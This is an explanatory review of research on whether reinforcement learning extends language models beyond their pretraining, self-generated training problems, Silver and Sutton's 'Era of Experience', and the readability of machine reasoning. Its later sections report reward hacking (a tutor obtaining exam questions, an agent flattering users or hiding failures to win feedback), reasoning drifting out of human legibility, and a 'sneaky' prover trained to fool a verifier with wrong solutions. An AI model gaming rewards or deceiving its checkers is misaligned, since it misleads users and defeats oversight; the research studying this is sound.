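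To see how much guessing mattered in mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked, and the RL model had one for 23. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 questions and the RL model for 4. So guessing does not explain most of the base models' successes on these questions, though the AIME sample is tiny.

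Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL models' lines of reasoning were already present in their base models. Their evidence for this is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over all tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. The RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own more typical answers.

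This supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because they used only two problems and an average over a long answer can hide one decisive step. If the base model gave a single token a one-in-a-million chance, that token would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%. The base model might assign high probability to nearly all of the text and still almost never generate the idea that solves the problem.

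Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy R1's reasoning did better than its own base model at every k, so distillation can add abilities that RL did not add in these experiments. But those abilities came from R1, a far larger model that had itself gone through RL. The result leaves open whether RL took R1 beyond its own base model.

### Why rare answers tend to stay rare

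Reinforcement learning took AlphaGo Zero from random play to well beyond human level. Yue and colleagues point to the number of possible actions as a reason it might not take language models beyond their pretrained abilities. There are vastly more possible texts than sequences of Go moves worth considering, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The base model makes reinforcement learning possible by generating sensible answers, but it also keeps the search close to what it already tends to write. Self-play in Go also always provides successes to learn from, because even a program that plays at random wins half its games against itself, whereas a program that wrote random text would never prove a theorem.

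*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts the argument in terms of probability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no answer is strictly impossible. But RL can only reward answers the model produces. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million tries, and training draws a group of 16 answers each time the problem comes up. The problem would have to come up about 62,500 times, on average, before a group contained a correct answer, and until then GRPO would learn nothing from it.

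Even when RL does find correct answers, its effect depends on how common they were. In an idealised version of RL that the paper analyses, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, m, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the base model succeeds with probability c, the trained model succeeds with probability

mc / (1 − c + mc)

With m = 9, a success rate of 10% rises to 50%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about nine in a million, which is still too low to notice.

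This idealised RL never makes a model worse at anything, so it could not have produced the crossing in the two-problem example, where the success rate on the second problem fell from 2% to zero. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from ways real training differs from the ideal. One likely cause is that a single network handles every problem, so a change that helps with one problem can hurt performance on another.

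### ProRL and the problems gained and lost

Mingjie Liu and colleagues disputed the pessimistic view in a 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that base models match RL models only in subjects that pretraining has covered well, and that RL can expand a model's abilities considerably in others. ProRL trains for longer than usual and takes several steps to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform, such as periodically replacing the reference model for the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

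Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model and several larger RL models. Each model got between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question, depending on the test. In the table, a question counts as gained if only the trained model ever answered it correctly, and as lost if only its starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
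|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (version 2), mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 |
| ProRL (version 2), other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion parameters | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion parameters | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14 billion parameters | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL's results partly support Liu's argument. Most of the gains came outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of tries shown. On other puzzles it was only more reliable. In a hard version of graph colouring, where the solver must give connected points different colours, ProRL succeeded on the first try 96% of the time and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle. In both halves of the test, ProRL also lost more questions than it gained.

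Some of the gains and losses in the table are due to chance. By the paper's 95% confidence bound, a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, and might succeed if tested again. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain the difference between 16 and 23 in the last row, but not between ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

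Guessing is harder to rule out when k is this large. A program that picked numbers at random would answer more than 99.9% of AIME questions correctly at least once in 8,192 tries. ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME at that k and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%, but it is hard to learn much from the difference when guessing works so well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that with so many tries, even rare errors by the checker can affect the results. Guessing hardly helps on the programming test LiveCodeBench. On two editions of that test, RL barely changed which problems the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model could solve, with 6 gained and 8 lost.

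ProRL started with a model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, so its results do not measure how far RL can go beyond a model trained only on human text. A model that has already learned much of what a larger one learned through RL may have less left to discover.

Another experiment in the paper trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on the same problems, one with SFT and the other with RL. On Minerva, the RL copy scored 40.8% on the first try and the SFT copy 36.0%. With 256 tries, the SFT copy reached 66.9%, but the RL copy reached only 55.2%, below the starting model's 63.2%. The choice of problems therefore did not cause the RL copy's losses. However, SFT also provided worked solutions to learn from, while RL used only the model's own attempts.

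### Problems just beyond the training range

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that nobody knows exactly what was in the models' pretraining text. An RL model that solves a new kind of problem may have seen something similar before. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. A typical problem might give the number of elephants in one zoo and ask for the number of animals in another, with several quantities to work out in between.

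They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and allowed up to 128 tries in testing. An answer counted only if every step and the result were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on the first try but not with 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. The base model already solved almost all of these problems within 128 tries, so there was little room for improvement. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, improved accuracy with 128 tries on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model had almost never solved the longest problems. The largest improvement was 42 percentage points.

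The choice of training problems was crucial. The model learned nothing new from problems that the base model already solved reliably, and problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to produce useful rewards. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first try but solves within k tries, and choosing again as it improves. The model may then occasionally solve problems that were once out of reach, and RL can start to improve its performance on them. In principle, a model could improve a great deal this way without needing to solve a problem that was completely beyond it.

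The studies disagree partly because many of the tests that Yue and colleagues used leave little room for improvement at large k. On one set of 500 competition problems, for example, the base model scored 96.2% with 256 tries. But the base model scored much lower on Minerva, and RL still did not help at large k. The RL training may have contained too few problems of the right difficulty, or Minerva's questions may have depended on knowledge that practice can't supply.

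### New combinations and new strategies

The disagreement is also about what counts as new. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models acquire "genuinely new skills" during RL by combining old ones. A blog post of the same title describes the test task, predicting what a transformation will do to a string of characters. Suppose a model knows how to reverse a string and how to double each letter, but has never done one after the other. If RL teaches it to turn "ab" into "aabb" and then "bbaa", it has learned a new combination of skills it already had.

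Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, regard this kind of change as an improvement to an existing strategy. They tested whether RL could also produce a strategy the model had not been taught. Their problems used arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, with made-up names for the numbers so that the model could not simply rely on the arithmetic it knew. In some problems the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a given number, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

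Each kind of problem has a natural strategy. If the starting number is 5 and the operations are to add 3 and multiply by 4, working forwards gives 8, then 32, which leaves a remainder of 10. Getting from 10 back to 5 is easier if you start at the end and undo each operation. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions of two to five steps. One was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and the third on both, assigned at random. After fine-tuning, all three were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then trained them with RL on problems with six to nine steps.

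The version that had both strategies learned which to use for each problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of problem. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Each got better at the problems that suited its strategy and made almost no progress on the rest. Neither learned the missing strategy, although it would have earned many more rewards.

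This is the clearest evidence that the starting model limits what RL can achieve, because the researchers knew which strategies they had taught the model and could see that RL added no new ones. However, the model was small, and it was trained for at most 1,000 RL steps with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Longer training or a weaker penalty might produce a different result. The fine-tuning had also trained the model so strongly to write solutions in one way that it may rarely have tried others.

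Whether recombination is a serious limit depends on what it can produce. Every strategy AlphaZero discovered in chess is a combination of legal moves, and most mathematical proofs combine steps from earlier proofs. A model that can only combine what it knows could still produce results that nobody has reached, if it finds the right combination. The forward-only model failed for a different reason, which is that it never tried the idea it needed.

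### What pretraining has to supply

If RL works by selecting and combining, the starting model needs to contain enough to select from. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how much is enough in another experiment. They presented the same arithmetic in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often simple examples in that setting appeared in pretraining. When these examples made up none or only 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. A little human data may therefore be enough to get RL started in a subject, but practice may not make up for having none.

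In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what a model needs in order to learn from poor rewards. They trained Qwen and Llama models with as few as eight problems, with wrong answers marked as correct, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. They used only problems that the model solved at least once in 16 tries. The smaller models never solved any of one set of graph problems, so there were no correct answers to reward, and the researchers had to use larger models.

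When trained on eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining improved for about 300 steps and gained 30 percentage points on a separate test. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model earned nearly the maximum reward after 55 steps but gained only 11 points. It had largely memorised the answers, and its written steps often did not support them. A lack of variety does not explain the smaller gain, because the Llama models' answers were more varied than the Qwen models'.

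The researchers then tried to repair the Llama model before RL. Fine-tuning it on examples with the full intermediate reasoning allowed it to learn from all three kinds of poor reward, but fine-tuning it on finished solutions to the same problems did not. This fits DeepSeek's argument that finished solutions leave out what a model most needs to learn. Further pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect of the reasoning examples but could not replace them. However, Rahman and colleagues found the reasoning examples necessary for one small model under poor supervision, and Llama models could improve without them when given several hundred problems and correct rewards.

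Their study also mentions earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement from it must come from abilities the model already had. These results have often not carried over between model families, which suggests that they depend on a particular model's pretraining.

In much smaller models, RL has also done better than training on good examples. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch to solve problems by drawing each step as an image. The models had no text pretraining and learned from generated problems with worked solutions. The researchers then continued training from the same starting point with either RL or SFT on optimal solutions, using the same amount of computation for each. For models with 130 million parameters,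 RL was better on all six tasks. On word problems, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while SFT reached at most 39.0%.

On one of the arithmetic tasks, the RL model learned to take smaller steps than those in its examples, averaging 4.0 images per solution instead of 3.4. A longer solution was evidently easier for this network to carry out correctly than the shortest one. The best solution for an expert can be a poor example for a learner that makes different mistakes.

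The comparison somewhat exaggerates RL's advantage. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a model of the same size reached 78.6% on word problems with supervised training alone, so 39.0% was not the most a model could learn from examples. Four of the six tasks also replaced GRPO with a simpler procedure that trains the model on its own successful attempts. Chu and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@k, so their result is evidence against an example ceiling but is little evidence either way about a starting-model ceiling.

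### Human text as a ceiling and as a starting point

The table compares the studies that tested most directly whether RL adds abilities.

| Study | Starting model | RL problems | Did RL add abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly base models, 7–32 billion parameters | Standard mathematics, programming and image questions | Very few, and it lost some |
| Wu and colleagues | Mostly models that already reasoned well, 1.5–14 billion | Varied, including puzzles | A few, mostly outside mathematics, but it lost more |
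| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Pretrained from scratch, 100 million | Slightly longer than in pretraining | Yes, it solved longer problems |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Fine-tuned on known strategies, 1.5 billion | Longer than in fine-tuning | It improved known strategies but added none |

For the usual few hundred steps of RL on familiar kinds of problem, the starting model seems to act as a ceiling or close to one. RL makes good answers far more reliable, which is what most users care about, but it lets the model solve few problems that it couldn't already solve with enough tries. When the training problems are slightly harder than what the model can do reliably, the evidence suggests that human text is a starting point rather than a ceiling. The model still needs the basic skills, and probably at least one example of the right general approach.

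Even if the starting model sets a ceiling on RL, that ceiling may be above human level. A base model's rare answers can combine ideas from people who never read each other's work, and some of those combinations may be correct and new. Just by making such answers common, RL could produce a system that outperforms every person whose writing it learned from. Models that solve open problems in mathematics have gone beyond the solutions people had written, but we cannot tell from a solved problem how often the base model would have found the same solution by itself.

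These experiments are also small compared with the training of leading models. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and their own training run lasted 450 steps. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps. More RL could make the losses worse, as it did in their run, or it could let a model gradually learn to solve problems that were once out of reach. The experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the supply of problems. To keep a model improving, people must keep finding, or a program must keep generating, problems that the model can only just solve, along with a reliable way to check the answers.

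## Attempts to do without human data altogether, 2025–2026

In 2025, several research groups had language models write their own practice problems, which removed one more human contribution from training. That April, Silver and Sutton had argued for a much larger change, in which AI systems would learn mainly by acting in the world and measuring what happens.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". It gives no figures for either claim. It correctly adds that even an unlimited supply of human data would leave out theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. However, a model trained on human data may still discover some of them by combining existing ideas.

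They argue that having a model write extra training text would solve the problem only briefly if the procedure for writing it never changes, because a stronger model would soon outgrow it. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the player.

Silver and Sutton also worry about inherited errors. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved on from these ideas by running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system without contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". More data from the same people cannot correct the mistakes they share. However, human records contain measurements as well as theories. Astronomers had published the anomaly in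 Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, so a careful reader could have found evidence against Newton's mechanics in the existing data.

They therefore want agents that keep learning for months or years and that act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. They also expect these agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

### Grounded rewards

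The last step in Silver and Sutton's argument is that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they come from the consequences of what a system does. A human rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and strength measurements for a system that designs materials.

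No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so they sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns by RL to maximise a reward built from measured outcomes. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts how the reward combines those outcomes. In symbols, if w stands for the adjustable settings of the reward, the scheme looks for

the w that maximises E[user feedback on π_w], where π_w is the policy that maximises E[total reward under w]

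Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward is one point for every 1,000 extra steps a day. The agent finds a plan that adds 5,000 steps and scores 5 points, but the user loses an hour of sleep a day. The user complains of exhaustion, so the reward now also subtracts 4 points for each hour of lost sleep. The old plan now scores only 1 point, and a gentler one that adds 2,000 steps with no lost sleep scores 2. One complaint has changed what the agent learns from thousands of later measurements. Silver and Sutton would use a neural network instead of a few fixed weights, but the principle is the same.

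The scheme ultimately depends on human opinion, though people are judging results they have experienced. This raises the ceiling set by human raters but doesn't remove it, since a user can report that she is tired but not that the plan will damage her knees in 20 years.

### What raters can recognise

Silver and Sutton write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", but they cite no experiment that measures it. The claim is too strong if it means that a system cannot become better than its raters at the task itself. Someone who cannot factor 8,633 can still check that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. Similarly, RL can try thousands of answers, and the rater only has to recognise the good ones.

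The ceiling is therefore set by what people can judge, and it depends on whether their mistakes are random or shared. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98% of the time, so even poor judges can supply a good reward. But if the better answer looks odd and each rater picks it only 45% of the time, the majority will pick it about 16% of the time, and training will mostly push the system towards the worse answer. A panel of professionals asked to score AlphaGo's move 37 as soon as it appeared might well have made this kind of mistake.

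In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak language model in place of human raters. They fine-tuned a stronger model on the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers. Their measure was

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

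If the weak supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Students consistently did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a change to the training that gave weight to the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Students recovered much less of the gap when they predicted which chatbot answers people prefer, the test most like real training with raters.

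So a system can outperform the judge that trained it, at least when it already has the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, and the weak labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use. Such labels would help less with a discovery nobody has written down, which is the case Silver and Sutton care about most.

### How Absolute Zero writes its own problems

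Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, wanted to avoid both weak teachers and human-written problems. They had one language model both propose and solve programming problems, and used Python to check the results. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might square a number and add 1, so an input of 3 gives 10.

The loop has four steps:

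1. As proposer, the model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different program and input.
2. Python runs the program. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise it records the output.
3. As solver, the model sees part of the problem and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. In the example, −3 would also be a correct input for 10.
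4. Python checks the answers, and training updates the model in both roles.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's average success rate on the problem:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 when one attempt is correct, 0.5 when four are correct, and 0.125 when seven are correct. It earns nothing when none or all are correct. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve.

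The researchers started with a single trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have managed without it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code then improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on a set of mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming. Its combined average was 50.4%, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

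Much of that lead may come from the choice of starting model. When Zhao and colleagues began with the general-purpose Qwen model instead, the combined average was 46.8%. Other researchers had trained the same model on human-selected mathematics problems, reaching 46.3% with 8,500 problems and 48.6% with 57,000. A Llama model gained 3.2 points from training on problems it wrote itself and 4.5 from human-selected ones. Self-written problems therefore seem about as useful as human ones at this scale, but there is little sign yet that human problems were limiting the models.

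Larger models benefited more. The code-specialised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. After about 200 steps, the smallest stopped improving on tasks like those in training. Learning to propose problems made only a small difference. When the researchers trained the general-purpose model only to solve problems, its average was 1.4 points lower than when they trained it to do both.

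### R-Zero and the problem of repetition

Python can check programs, but it can't check every mathematics question a model might invent. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

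r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree and falls to zero when all of them do. The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and the cycle begins again.

According to the *R-Zero* project page, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, then to 48.4% and 49.1% in the second and third rounds. About five-sixths of the gain therefore came in the first round. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it declined.

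One reason may be that the Solver's majority answers became less reliable. VentureBeat reports that 79% of them were correct in the first round, and that this share fell as the questions got harder. The Solver can learn from labels that are 79% correct, much as the students of weak supervisors did. But if it makes the same mistake in six of its ten answers, training rewards the mistake. By Silver and Sutton's standard, R-Zero is closer to an echo chamber than Absolute Zero is, because nothing outside the model checks its answers.

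Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found another cause of the decline. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so the Challenger can repeat old questions in later rounds or disguise them. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits becomes one about the wheels of vehicles, and the Solver practises the same calculation again. Li and colleagues had a separate model translate each question into a short program, so that disguised copies would look alike. They then penalised the Challenger for repeating anything from earlier rounds, and mixed some old questions into the Solver's training. Their 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds.

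Their comparison also includes *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a model by having it play zero-sum games against itself. The table shows average scores on the same seven mathematics tests for two Qwen base models.

| Method | What decides whether an answer or move was good | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | 46.4% | 52.7% |
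| SPIRAL | The result of the game | 47.0% | – |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | Majority vote | 52.6% | 56.5% |

Gaps of about a point mean little here, because Huang and colleagues report two averages for R-Zero's larger model, 53.7% and 54.7%. The tests also favour R-Zero and R-Diverse, which train models on mathematics, while Absolute Zero uses programming and SPIRAL uses games.

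Putting a little human data back helps too. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Challenger sees a few human-written examples, and the Solver practises on some human problems along with the invented ones. This delayed R-Zero's plateau and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to about three points above R-Zero's.

Other successors extend the method to new kinds of tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws images for the solver to reason about. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. If the judge comes from the same model, training would be limited by that model's judgment instead of a human rater's.

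All of these methods start from models already trained on human text, although they are often described as learning from "zero data". Huang told VentureBeat that such systems could surpass people because human knowledge no longer limits them, but the results suggest that human text still matters a great deal. In Absolute Zero, the code-specialised Qwen model began 3.6 points behind the general-purpose one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so the models' earlier training affected how much they gained from practice. *Agent0*, which gives the models tools, describes earlier methods of this kind as restricted by the model's inherent capabilities. The main results also measure accuracy with one answer per question, or an average over several, rather than pass@k, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from problems that the base models could already solve occasionally.

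### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue a more radical approach. Silver left DeepMind and set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and has since hired three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar. Its stated goal, quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The plan relies on RL and on world models, which are learned simulations that let an agent predict the consequences of its actions.

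Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, while self-taught systems are like a renewable fuel because they can keep learning without limit (reported in Folha de Pernambuco, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*).

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch in July 2026. Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces, so it cannot make real discoveries. Oak Lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it acts and runs on only 20 watts, about as much power as a human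 brain uses.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They cite what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore an approximation that it must keep correcting. This reasoning would count against both R-Zero and training on a fixed collection of human text.

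Neither company appears to have published experimental results by early October 2026. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as having "no product". The funding and the founders' records show that experienced people take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

### No cheap simulator and no clean score

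AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. If a health agent needed eight weeks to see the effect of an exercise plan, trying 4.9 million plans one after another would take about 750,000 years. A million users could try them in about nine months, but they would have to follow the bad plans as well as the good ones, and a system that starts without human data would propose mostly bad plans at first.

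Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. Part of their answer is a world model, which the agent can use to test a plan before anyone follows it. This would reduce the number of real trials, but an agent that searches a flawed model hard enough will find plans that look good only because of the flaws. The agent then needs real experience to correct the model, and that experience is slow to gather. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in this slowness, since waiting for physical experiments may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

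Real outcomes are also much noisier than the result of a game. One of their examples is an agent that tries to reduce global warming and receives a reward based on measurements of carbon dioxide. Those measurements depend on the whole world economy, so the agent could learn almost nothing from them about whether its last action had helped. Programming and mathematics are exceptions, since a computer can run a program or check a formal proof in seconds. This helps explain why most of the successes since 2025 come from those fields.

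### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) that the essay leaves open how to specify a reward that produces the behaviour people want. This problem hardly arises in Go, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted. Exam results and heart rates are stand-ins for what people want. A tutor that maximises exam results could do so by teaching Spanish well or by obtaining the questions in advance, and a more capable tutor would have more ways to obtain them.

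Silver and Sutton reply that, in the upper level of their scheme, users who notice something going wrong can give feedback that changes the reward, and with it the agent's behaviour. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole, but they admit that it offers no guarantee.

But the agent can also influence the feedback. It could earn a good report by solving the user's problem, by flattering her or by hiding what went wrong. Step-by-step correction works as long as people notice problems early and the agent doesn't get in the way, and both conditions become harder to meet as the agent gets more capable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Their scheme may well be enough for a fitness coach, but making it work for the superhuman agents the essay is about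 is still largely a research problem.

### What human data saves

A system that starts without human data also has to find its first successes by itself. This was easy in Go but very hard in StarCraft. Silver and Sutton accept that human data has reduced the need for exploration. Even AlphaProof, the mathematics system they cite as a recent example of learning from experience, began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own.

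Supporters of training without human data can reply that human data speeds up learning at first but does not always give the best results in the long run. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and overtook programs that had started with human games. With enough computation, the same might happen in other fields, and a self-taught system might then avoid mistakes that every model trained on human text has inherited. So far, there is little evidence for this outside games.

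Human data is more than a shortcut when an agent has to share people's conventions, as in Diplomacy. Silver and Sutton's definition of experience allows for interaction with people, including conversation, so their agents could learn such conventions that way. But they would get this information from people one conversation at a time, whereas a base model can get it from billions of pages.

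## Whether written machine reasoning stays readable, 2024–2026

Language models also learn from human text how to put reasoning into words. If agents that learn from experience find more efficient ways of thinking, as Silver and Sutton expect, people may no longer be able to read their chains of thought. The chains of thought could also stay readable but no longer accurately reflect how the model reaches its answers.

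### What holds reasoning near human language

As with R1-Zero, a reward for correct answers alone is the same whether the reasoning is clear or garbled. Suppose a model sometimes reasons in half-sentences and invented abbreviations. If the abbreviations save space and let the model get further before it reaches the length limit, garbled reasoning will lead to correct answers more often than clear reasoning, and training will make it more common.

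Reasoning stays readable mainly because RL starts from a pretrained model, which already strongly tends to write the way people do. RL cannot reinforce a private code that the model never writes in. Fine-tuning on example solutions narrows the style further, as it did for R1, which was also rewarded for keeping to one language.

Many training methods add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose the reference model would use some odd word at a certain point once in 1,000 times, and the trained model uses it half the time. The KL divergence at that point is

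0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.76

If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, an odd word like this lowers the model's reward by about 0.003, while a correct answer adds 1. Using the word therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If the penalty adds up over the whole text, about 360 such words cancel the reward for a correct answer. A light penalty therefore allows a few odd habits but discourages complete gibberish, as long as the reference model stays the same. R1-Zero's reference model changed, which left more room for its style to drift.

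### Solutions that people struggled to check

In an experiment at OpenAI, a light KL penalty did not keep a model's solutions readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used RL to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model had first been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written derivations. During RL its accuracy rose, and its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

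In a study summarized in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from different stages of a model's training. The contractors judged solutions from before RL reliably, but they were slower on solutions from after RL and made nearly twice as many errors. They had the most trouble with problems that the model itself could not reliably solve, which is where a human check would be most useful. Length probably explains some of the decline, since a longer solution is harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every sentence is clear.

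To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, which scored how convincing each solution was. The large model, the prover, alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, so a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

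In the helpful role, a solution earned a positive reward only if it was correct and more convincing to a weak reader than the average solution to the same problem. Suppose four solutions score 2 points above average for convincingness, 1 above, exactly average and 3 below, and only the second is wrong. The first earns 2. The second earns −1 because it is wrong, and the other two earn −1 because they are no more convincing than average, even though they are correct.

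After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before RL. The researchers were surprised that text written for a small model also became easier for people to check. But when the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high and legibility was poor, and when it was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable.

The remedy also reduced accuracy. OpenAI reports that the model achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the remedy and 80% with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, but they think they may have overestimated it because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text.

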